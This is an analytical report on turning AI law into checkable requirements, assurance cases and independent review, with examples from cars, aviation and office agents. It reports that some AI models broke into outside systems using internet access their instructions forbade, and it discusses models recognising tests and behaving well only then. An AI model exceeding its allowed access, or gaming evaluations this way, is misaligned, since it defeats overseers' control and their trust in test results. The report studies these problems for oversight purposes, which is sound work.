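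In each case, someone has made the legal judgement in advance and turned it into a number or a formal rule. This is very useful because the people who run the test don't have to repeat the judgement. The judgement can still be wrong, and an authority can overturn a presumption of conformity by showing that a system does not comply with the Act even though it meets the standard.

### Fixing a number: a declared pass rate

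Without a standard for accuracy or robustness, providers have to choose their own numbers. A bad choice can be expensive, since breaches of the high-risk requirements carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, suggest that providers declare each number openly and give reasons for it. They offer 43 checks for systems built on language models, which run automatically before, during and after each software release. For robustness, the required pass rate is:

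τ_deploy = max(τ_floor, τ_baseline − δ)

Here τ_baseline is the pass rate the provider claims in its technical documentation, and δ is the largest drop the provider will tolerate. τ_floor is a minimum for the field, taken from a published benchmark, or from a harmonised standard once one exists. The system passes if the measured rate is at least τ_deploy. The software records all three inputs with their sources so an assessor can dispute them.

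Suppose a provider claims that its chatbot resists 96 percent of attacks, and the provider tolerates a drop of 3 points and accepts a floor of 90 percent. The chatbot must then resist at least 93 percent of attacks, which is 96 minus 3. If the provider had claimed only 91 percent, subtracting 3 points would give 88, so the floor of 90 would apply.

A provider can lower the performance its system must achieve by claiming less for it, but only down to the required minimum. This minimum is the main protection, and no harmonised standard sets one yet. General language model benchmarks are a poor substitute because they were not designed to determine how often a financial adviser may give forbidden advice.

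The formula also ignores sampling error. When Paul and Nandy tried their checks on a high-risk advisory chatbot, 8 percent of 200 attacks drew out prohibited advice, a pass rate of 92 percent. If those attacks were a random sample of the ones the chatbot will face, its true pass rate could be anywhere from about 87 to 95 percent. A cautious authority would compare the lower end of this range with the threshold.

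The checks found the same eight problems in the chatbot as a manual audit by lawyers and engineers. The audit took 72 hours of work and the checks took 18, including 14 that people spent reviewing the failures the software flagged. This is encouraging evidence that the checks save labor, although it comes from one of only two systems tested. It is weaker evidence about legal compliance, because Paul and Nandy defined failures by their own reading of the Act and expect others to disagree with it.

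Turning a legal term into a number can also leave a new ambiguity that someone has to resolve. The chatbot's staff reviewed 50 of its 12,000 daily answers, which Paul and Nandy judged far too few to detect a 5 percent deviation in quality with 95 percent confidence. If "detect" means finding at least one bad answer when 5 percent are bad, 59 answers are enough, only nine more than the staff reviewed. If it means estimating the share of bad answers to within 5 points, whatever that share is, they may need about 385.

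### Fixing a rule: temporal logic

Some requirements concern the order and timing of events, which a single pass rate describes badly. Sakano, An and colleagues (2025), in *ROVER*, write such requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for how measured quantities change over time. One of their examples is a simulated car in the video game *Mario Kart*. If the car leaves the track, it must return within 60 time steps:

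G[0,∞] (off track → F[0,60] on track)

G[0,∞] means "at every moment from the start", and F[0,60] means "at some moment in the next 60 steps". A car that leaves the track at step 100 and returns at step 145 obeys the rule, but one that leaves at step 300 and returns at step 375 breaks it, because it is off the track from step 300 through step 360. Anyone who checks a recording of the run against the rule will get the same result.

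The regulator in this scheme needs only recordings and never examines the controller's internal workings. Each run also gets a score for the margin by which it obeyed or broke the rule. For a speed limit of 90 km/h, the score is 90 minus the highest speed, so a run that peaks at 84 scores 6 and one that peaks at 102 scores −12. The regulator passes the results to the designers, who retrain the controller.

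The car obeyed the track rule in 8 of 100 runs before retraining and 99 of 100 afterwards. The worst violation was equally severe both times, with a score of −19. One failure in 100 independent runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 4.7 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The evidence that the car obeys this formal rule is statistical, as in any other test.

Sakano and colleagues report an average improvement of 43.8 percent across six rules, three for the game and three for a small wheeled robot, but the average calculated from their results is 39.5 percentage points. The difference seems to come from one rule, for which they report a rise from 9 to 36 percent as a gain of 53 points.

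### When compliance and safety come apart

A car could obey the track rule while spending 98 percent of its time off the track, by repeatedly leaving for 59 steps and returning for one. The regulator could close this loophole by limiting total time off the track, but would have to foresee the problem.

*AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report from the intergovernmental International Transport Forum, warns that manufacturers may tune automated vehicles to pass known test scenarios. It recommends that authorities keep updating the scenarios and choose some at random.

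In other cases a system gets worse after it has passed. The advisory chatbot looked up answers in a collection of documents that its owner rebuilt every week. Over six weeks, three of these rebuilds coincided with a rise in the share of answers containing invented facts, from 3.2 to 7.1 percent on a fixed set of questions. The Act requires a new conformity assessment only after a "substantial modification", and Paul and Nandy think that a rebuild like this doesn't clearly count as one, because the model itself stays the same. The old assessment could therefore stand even though the error rate had more than doubled. The chatbot may well have breached the Act's duty to perform consistently, but the Act may not require a new check when performance declines in this way.

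The provider of a safe system can also break the law. Even if a hiring tool never made a mistake, its provider would breach the Act by deleting the logs after five months. Without logs, nobody could establish that the tool makes no mistakes. Much of what the Act requires, including documentation, logging and declared metrics, makes a system's performance easier to measure without improving it.

The legal consequences of a failure may not match the harm it does either. Paul and Nandy's other test system, which wrote marketing copy, had a safety filter that let through 34 percent of 150 claims designed to be technically true but misleading. Its output also lacked the machine-readable label that the Act requires for generated content. They listed the missing label, but not the weak filter, among the violations that could lead to a penalty. The misleading claims are probably the bigger problem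 for a customer deciding what to buy.

### Rules for aircraft and cars

Regulators of aircraft and cars have fixed more than the AI Act does, but each set of rules still leaves something to judgement.

| Rules | What they fix | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | A duty to declare accuracy | What level is appropriate |
| US Standard No. 127 | Speeds, light levels and test mannequins | Whether the tests resemble real streets |
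| Aviation software | A failure rate for the aircraft and a list of tasks for programmers | Whether the tasks achieve that rate |
| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | An indicative rate of deaths per hour | Whether the maker's evidence supports it |

Under DO-178C, the main aviation software standard, makers of the most critical programs have to meet 71 objectives, such as tracing all code to a requirement and testing every condition that can change a decision. Auditors can check whether a company did this work. But, as Littlewood and Strigini objected, the work doesn't show that the software stays within the limit of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and regulators don't ask software makers to demonstrate that it does.

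These objectives also suit learned models badly. Nobody can trace an individual parameter of a pedestrian detector to a requirement. The detector performs mostly the same multiplications and additions on every image, so testing it on a handful of images can execute nearly all the code while revealing very little about its behaviour. In November 2025, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, proposed its first detailed guidance on trustworthy AI in aviation.

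For fully automated vehicles, an EU regulation from 2022 suggests a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95 percent confidence that a vehicle meets this limit takes 30 million hours without a death. At an average of 25 mph, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times what Waymo had driven by June 2026. No maker can show this before its first sale, so the regulation also relies on track tests and audits of the company's safety management. The UN regulation on automated driving, whose text a working party approved in January 2026, likewise requires a safety case.

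Another option is to require that automated vehicles be at least as safe as human drivers. The International Transport Forum says that such simple comparisons are hard to use for certification, partly because they can miss changes in who bears the risk. Suppose human drivers in a city cause 100 deaths a year, 80 of them in cars and 20 among pedestrians. If automated vehicles caused 70, with 40 in cars and 30 among pedestrians, there would be 30 percent fewer deaths overall but 50 percent more pedestrian deaths. An authority has to decide whether that is acceptable, and it can't do so from the total alone.

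### Whether Article 15 suits agents

Clause 4 of Article 15 describes robustness largely as fault tolerance, the ability to keep working when something goes wrong with a part or its surroundings. It mentions errors, faults, redundancy and backup plans. This description covers problems like a failed radar, but an agent can also perform badly when all its parts are working.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had its language model, Claude, run a small office vending machine. The agent repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and offered employees steep discounts when they asked. A later version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A backup copy would presumably have made similar mistakes. The employees were the machine's intended customers, so it is hard to call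 them "unauthorised third parties" under clause 5.

Unlike a vending machine, an agent that allocates housing assistance would be high-risk, and applicants might talk it into exceptions in much the same way. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that accuracy, consistency and robustness are "conceptually ill-suited" to agents, although they think robustness comes closest to the real concerns.

The Act's wording is still broad enough to include such failures. Clause 4 mentions errors that arise when a system interacts with people, and a recital that AESIA quotes refers to "unexpected situations" and to harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour. A standard could therefore define giving in to a persuasive applicant as an error and specify how to test for it, without any change to the Act. If lawmakers had written exact tests into the Act in 2024, they would probably have written them for the image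 classifiers and scoring models of the time.

This defence is convincing only if someone writes such a standard. The robustness project has no draft, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy project as not specific to any sector. A standard that general is more likely to specify how to measure a property than what score a housing agent needs. Gardhouse and colleagues also worry that industry's role in writing standards could weaken the limits on agents. Until such a standard exists, the provider of a housing agent would choose the metric, set the threshold and assess its own compliance.

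## What assurance for compliance has to show

A provider that chooses its own metric and threshold has to convince others that it chose well and that its system passes. Safety engineers do this with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. A safety case is an assurance case about safety. In a set of slides, NCC Group (2026), a British security company, quotes an international standard that defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. A claim can be true without such grounds. For example, a brake may fail only once in a billion encounters even though its maker has no way to test this.

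### Claim, argument, evidence and doubt

The program that stops the office agent from paying unapproved accounts is a simple example. The company claims that the agent never pays an account outside the approved list. It argues that every payment goes through this program, which compares the account number with the list, so a forbidden payment would require a fault in the program or another route to the bank. The evidence is a review of the code, 500 test payments that the program refused, and the bank's record of who can move money. The known doubt is that someone might add a fraudster to the list. Criminals often try to make this happen by posing as a supplier and emailing to say that they have changed banks.

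Larger claims work the same way, except that engineers split them into smaller ones until evidence can settle each one directly. An assurance case should also list doubts separately, though definitions often mention only claims, argument and evidence. If the doubts aren't listed, a reader can't tell whether the writer solved a problem or never thought of it.

### Seven links between a law and a system

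An assurance case for compliance has to connect the words of a law to the behaviour of a particular system. The connection holds only if all of the following are true:

1. The provider has stated the operating domain.
2. It has turned the legal requirement into one that someone can check, with a threshold.
3. It has measured the right property, with an uncertainty small enough for that threshold.
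4. Its evidence about components supports the claim about the whole system.
5. The system, or someone watching it, notices when conditions leave the domain.
6. Every update makes the provider reassess whatever the update could affect.
7. The provider has declared what it still doesn't know.

If a provider is 95 percent confident in each of the seven links, its confidence that all seven hold could be as low as 65 percent, because seven doubts of 5 percent can add up to 35 percent. To be 95 percent confident in the whole chain even in that worst case, it needs to be about 99.3 percent confident in each link.

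In *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) draw on work by Simon Burton and others to trace such doubts about learned systems to three sources. The environment is complicated, sensors capture only part of it, and the model makes mistakes when processing the sensor data. They call the resulting loss of trust in the argument itself "assurance uncertainty".

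This uncertainty can contribute more to the overall risk than the estimated failure rate does. Suppose a maker argues that a brake fails in one encounter in 1,000, but there is a 5 percent chance that the argument is unsound and the brake really fails in one in 20. The overall chance of failure is then 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.35 percent. Nearly three-quarters of that comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so repeating the same tests would barely reduce it, and the maker would do better to look for a mistake in the argument.

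### The chain for emergency braking

Suppose a car maker claims that its brake prevents 999 of every 1,000 pedestrian collisions that braking could prevent, at speeds of 10 to 73 km/h on dry roads, by day or night.

| Link | Evidence that would do | Assumption most likely to break |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | A list of speeds, light levels, weather and road users that matches recordings of real driving | The list includes everything that affects the detector |
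| Checkable requirement | The tests in Standard No. 127, plus a reasoned limit for real streets | Drivers stay as attentive as they were without the brake |
| Valid measurement | 3,000 encounters from across the domain without a failure | The detector reacts to mannequins and simulated people as it does to real ones |
| Components to system | A failure limit for each part, with a total no higher than the system's limit | Each part performs well enough for what the next part needs |
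| Departures from the domain | Trials in which fog or dirt builds up until the brake should warn the driver and switch off | The monitor still works in conditions that blind the detector |
| Updates | A rule for which tests each change requires, and results for every release | A change to one part leaves the evidence about the others valid |
| Remaining unknowns | A list of open doubts, with the name of the person who accepted each | Someone searched for doubts that the maker would rather not find |

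Standard No. 127 sets an exact requirement for the test track, but the law is vaguer about real streets. US makers also have to recall cars with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, and "unreasonable" is as open to interpretation as "appropriate". The maker therefore has to justify its own limit on how often the brake fails. Suppose it has 10 million cars on the road, each driving 15,000 km a year, and a driver fails to react to a pedestrian once in every 50 million km. The brake then has 3,000 chances a year to prevent a collision. If it fails once in 1,000 times, the cars hit three pedestrians a year, and if it fails once in 100 times, they hit 30. If drivers come to rely on the brake and look away twice as often, both numbers double even though the brake works as well as before.

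By the 3/n rule, 3,000 encounters without a failure are just enough to support the claim. The maker's whole fleet would take a year to have that many, so the maker has to test with mannequins and simulation before release. It can check these substitutes by comparing the detector's scores for mannequins and real people at the same distance and in the same light, but that check doesn't cover people whom the simulator never produces. For example, the simulator might never produce someone pushing a bicycle, as the woman killed by the Uber test car was. If 2 percent of real encounters involve such people, and the brake fails in a tenth of those, they alone cause a failure rate of 0.2 percent, twice the limit.

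The maker can link the parts to the whole by dividing the limit of ten failures in 10,000 encounters among the possible causes. It might allow six for late detection, two for errors in estimating distance, one for the brakes and one for causes it hasn't listed. The chance that at least one part fails can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so this argument holds even if the parts don't fail independently, unlike one that relies on backup sensors.

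The car can still hit someone when each part meets its own limit. Suppose the detector finds pedestrians by the time they are 40 metres away. At 70 km/h, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car stops in about 37 metres. With a full load and worn tyres, it may brake at only 5 m/s² and need about 44 metres. Both the detector and the brakes meet their specifications, but the detector's specification doesn't account for the longer stopping distance.

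After release, the maker can check some of these assumptions against fleet data. Locherer and colleagues recommend safety performance indicators, measurements that test whether the safety argument still holds. In their example, a person detector raises an alert if it misses someone in more than a set number of successive frames, such as five. If the argument allows such a run in one of every 10,000 sightings, a million sightings should contain about 100 such runs. A count of 300 would refute the assumption, perhaps before anyone gets hurt.

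This indicator can count missed frames only for pedestrians the software eventually detects, so a detector that starts missing more people entirely could produce a lower count. The maker needs a second source, such as cases in which the driver braked hard and the detector reported nothing.

If the maker releases new software every month, it can't run 3,000 new encounters on the track for each update, so it has to argue that some of the old evidence still applies. That argument is reasonable for the brakes after a change to the detector, but it is much harder to make for the detector itself after retraining, given how much a verifier's results can vary with the random seed.

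### Where the chain breaks for an office agent

The company can restrict the payment agent's operating domain to PDF invoices in English, from suppliers on its list, for less than €2,000. Ordinary software can enforce most of these restrictions, even though anyone can email the agent. The AI Act's high-risk rules probably don't cover the agent, but the company still has to keep accurate accounts and pay its suppliers what it owes them. It can turn these duties into a requirement that no more than one payment in 1,000 has the wrong account or amount. So far the agent's chain is about as sound as the brake's. A housing agent's chain would already have failed, because nobody has settled what a correct allocation is.

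The payment agent's chain fails first at measurement. If an auditor checks 3,000 random payments and finds no mistakes, that is enough evidence about ordinary errors but very little about fraud. If one invoice in 5,000 is forged, there is a 55 percent chance that the sample contains none. The auditor can plant 300 forgeries, and if the agent rejects them all, it probably pays fewer than 1 percent of forgeries like those. But a fraudster will try other kinds, and the model may recognise the planted ones as a test.

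The later links are weak too. The approved list helps show where money goes, but not whether the company owed it. A system can leave its domain without the experts who run it noticing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which its models broke into real outside systems after a misconfiguration gave them internet access that their instructions ruled out. Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of the four. A supplier may also change the model behind the agent without the deploying company's knowledge, perhaps before the auditor has finished measuring the old one.

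The company can avoid much of this by claiming only that losses are capped. Suppose the payment program refuses more than €10,000 of payments a day, and a clerk checks every payment the next morning before releasing that day's money. The agent can then lose at most €10,000 between checks, whatever the model outputs. This claim depends on a short program and an attentive clerk, so the company doesn't have to measure how well the model detects forgeries. But the claim is also much weaker, because it would still be true if the agent lost the full €10,000 every day.

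### Conformity under EU machinery law

Locherer and colleagues want assurance cases to become the standard way to get official approval before sale ("homologation" in their title) for learned safety components in industrial machines, such as a camera system that stops a robot arm when a person comes near. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires a notified body, an outside assessor, for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour". Manufacturers can have the notified body examine a sample of the product and then control production themselves, have it assess their whole quality system, or have it examine each machine.

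The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", which could mean any model that learned during training or only one that keeps learning in use. On the narrower reading, the rule wouldn't cover a detector whose parameters are frozen before sale. Locherer and colleagues want lawmakers to resolve this. They say the AI Act adds its own checks, in which the notified body can have access to the training data and the model and can ask for retraining. They wrote before the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, so a manufacturer should compare these checks with the current text.

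Neither law mentions assurance cases. Locherer and colleagues propose them because a notified body can't test a learned component exhaustively and has no written rule to compare it with. They adapt the idea of an "efficient" argument, which a busy assessor can judge without testing the whole system again. Developers build such an argument by using tools and methods that others have already qualified, stating claims as numbers, choosing models and assumptions that an assessor can understand, and showing how each piece of evidence supports the claim above it. This approach favours small, well-understood networks over large ones.

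Locherer and colleagues also explain why existing test catalogues may stop working. One test checks whether a sensor can detect a black cylinder. A conventional sensor that passes will probably detect other dark objects of that size, but a learned detector could have memorised black cylinders. They suggest that certifiers build representative test sets that manufacturers haven't seen.

The proposal matches the laws' requirements to parts of an argument, and the match is convincing, particularly for risk management and monitoring after sale. But the paper contains no finished case and no trial with a notified body, so we don't know whether assessors would reach the same verdict on the same argument. Locherer and colleagues also want assessors to be able to examine claims, arguments and evidence in isolation. That saves time, but it could miss problems like the car with worn tyres, where each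 claim is true on its own. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) takes a whole-system approach, which suits this kind of problem better.

Large manufacturers can spread the cost of qualified tools over many products, but small ones may not be able to afford them. Monitoring after sale needs the cooperation of the factory that bought the machine, and Locherer and colleagues accept that this won't always be possible or wanted.

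### When a safety case becomes paperwork

The best-known criticism of safety cases is in Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review of 2009, which examined the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in September 2006. The aircraft caught fire shortly after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. The review found that leaked fuel had probably ignited on a hot-air pipe. The aircraft's safety case, finished the year before the fire, should have identified the danger. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

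The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. Their work became filling in forms to document what everyone already believed. When the maker handed over its part of the work, about 40 percent of the hazards on its list were still open, and the customer didn't know how many. The people preparing the case showed confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and overlook evidence against it. The format of a safety case encourages this bias because the writer starts with the conclusion that the system is safe and then collects support for it.

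One reply is Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield and Rushby developed, in which the writers record "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false or a piece of evidence might not support it. Each defeater stays in the document with its answer, so a reviewer can judge whether the answer is good enough. For the braking system, one defeater would be that the detector has never been shown anyone pushing a bicycle. Recording defeaters helps catch oversights, but a team that believes its product is safe can still list weak objections that are easy to answer.

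Field data, such as a count of missed pedestrians, are harder to dispute because they don't depend on the maker's opinion. But decades of field data on the Nimrod contributed to the mistake. Engineers added in-flight refuelling in the 1980s, so earlier flights were no evidence about the danger from refuelling.

The remaining reply is independent review. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, whom Haddon-Cave also criticised, so appointing a reviewer isn't enough. The reviewer has to be willing to reject an argument even when its conclusion is probably true.

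### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, has done this several times. The AI company Anthropic publishes risk reports that resemble assurance cases. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a part on misalignment, the tendency of a model to act on aims that its developers didn't intend. That part contains eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims, and a list of limitations. One limitation is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, a problem that METR (2026) had raised in March when it reviewed an earlier report.

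In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe was low. They thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and much less because of their training or Anthropic's safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

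That last doubt is the most damaging to an assurance case. Suppose a safe model passes a set of tests 95 percent of the time and a dangerous one passes 80 percent of the time. Someone who was 90 percent sure that a model was safe should be only about 91 percent sure after it passes. Anthropic's claim that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely draws on several weaker claims about earlier models, training methods and test results. Together they can make a strong case if they are largely independent, but all of them could fail at once if models behave well only when they recognise a test. An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited also stops applying when the company trains a more capable one.

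An earlier review by METR (2026), published in May, gives a more concrete example of a true conclusion with poor support. Anthropic had argued in a February report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. It relied partly on an internal survey of how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

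A regulator who asked only whether METR agreed with Anthropic would have missed all this. The inadequate evidence matters for compliance even when the conclusion is right, because the next report will use the same method and its conclusion may be wrong.

METR had much better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold isn't yet a checkable requirement if an evaluator with access to extensive internal data can't tell whether a model has crossed it.

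Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could verify or refute, so talk of "auditing" them may be premature. This is right about loss of control, but an auditor can already check some other things AI systems do, such as whether an agent paid the right amounts.

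### What outside assessors need

Assessors first need information. The UK government sets out what kinds in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). They include:

- the requirements that define what the system is for and where its limits are
- its inputs, such as training data, and its outputs
- the algorithm that produced the model, and the model's parameters
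- records of monitoring, updates and repairs
- documents on who manages the system and how

How much access an assessor needs depends on the claim. To check the payment limit, she needs the short program and the bank's permissions, and can ignore the language model. To check whether a detector has memorised its test pictures, she needs the training data. To judge whether old evidence still applies after an update, she needs the record of changes, which a demonstration of the finished product can't replace.

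She also has to be free to publish what she finds. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review, although it redacted nothing. For the November work, METR could at least disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything important. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. That is a legitimate reason, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on those points because they can't check it.

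The department's roadmap lists four obstacles to independent assurance in Britain. First, the quality of the services is unclear, since technical standards are still developing and the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance come from organisations not accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. The department also cites a finding that up to 38 percent of tools for governing AI may use metrics that could cause harm. Second, skills are scarce because the work combines machine learning, law and governance, and nobody has settled what an assessor should know. Third, developers are reluctant to share information. Fourth, developers and assessors have few places to work on new methods together.

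This industry is already large but has few agreed standards. The department counted 524 companies in 2024, with an estimated 12,500 employees. It considered accrediting these companies or certifying their methods, but judged the market too immature for either. Certifying a method could also lead people to think that experts agree on it when they don't. The department chose to start with the people working in the industry, through a consortium that would work towards a recognised profession. It also planned an £11 million fund for new methods.

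Starting with people makes sense while methods are changing, because a good assessor can reject a bad metric, even when an existing certificate still covers last year's method. But qualified assessors still need access. In the roadmap, a government that left office in 2026 promised to identify what information assessors need and explore how it could help them get it. One technical option is a secure enclave, a protected computing environment where an assessor can test a model without taking a copy of it. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, but developers still have to agree to take part.
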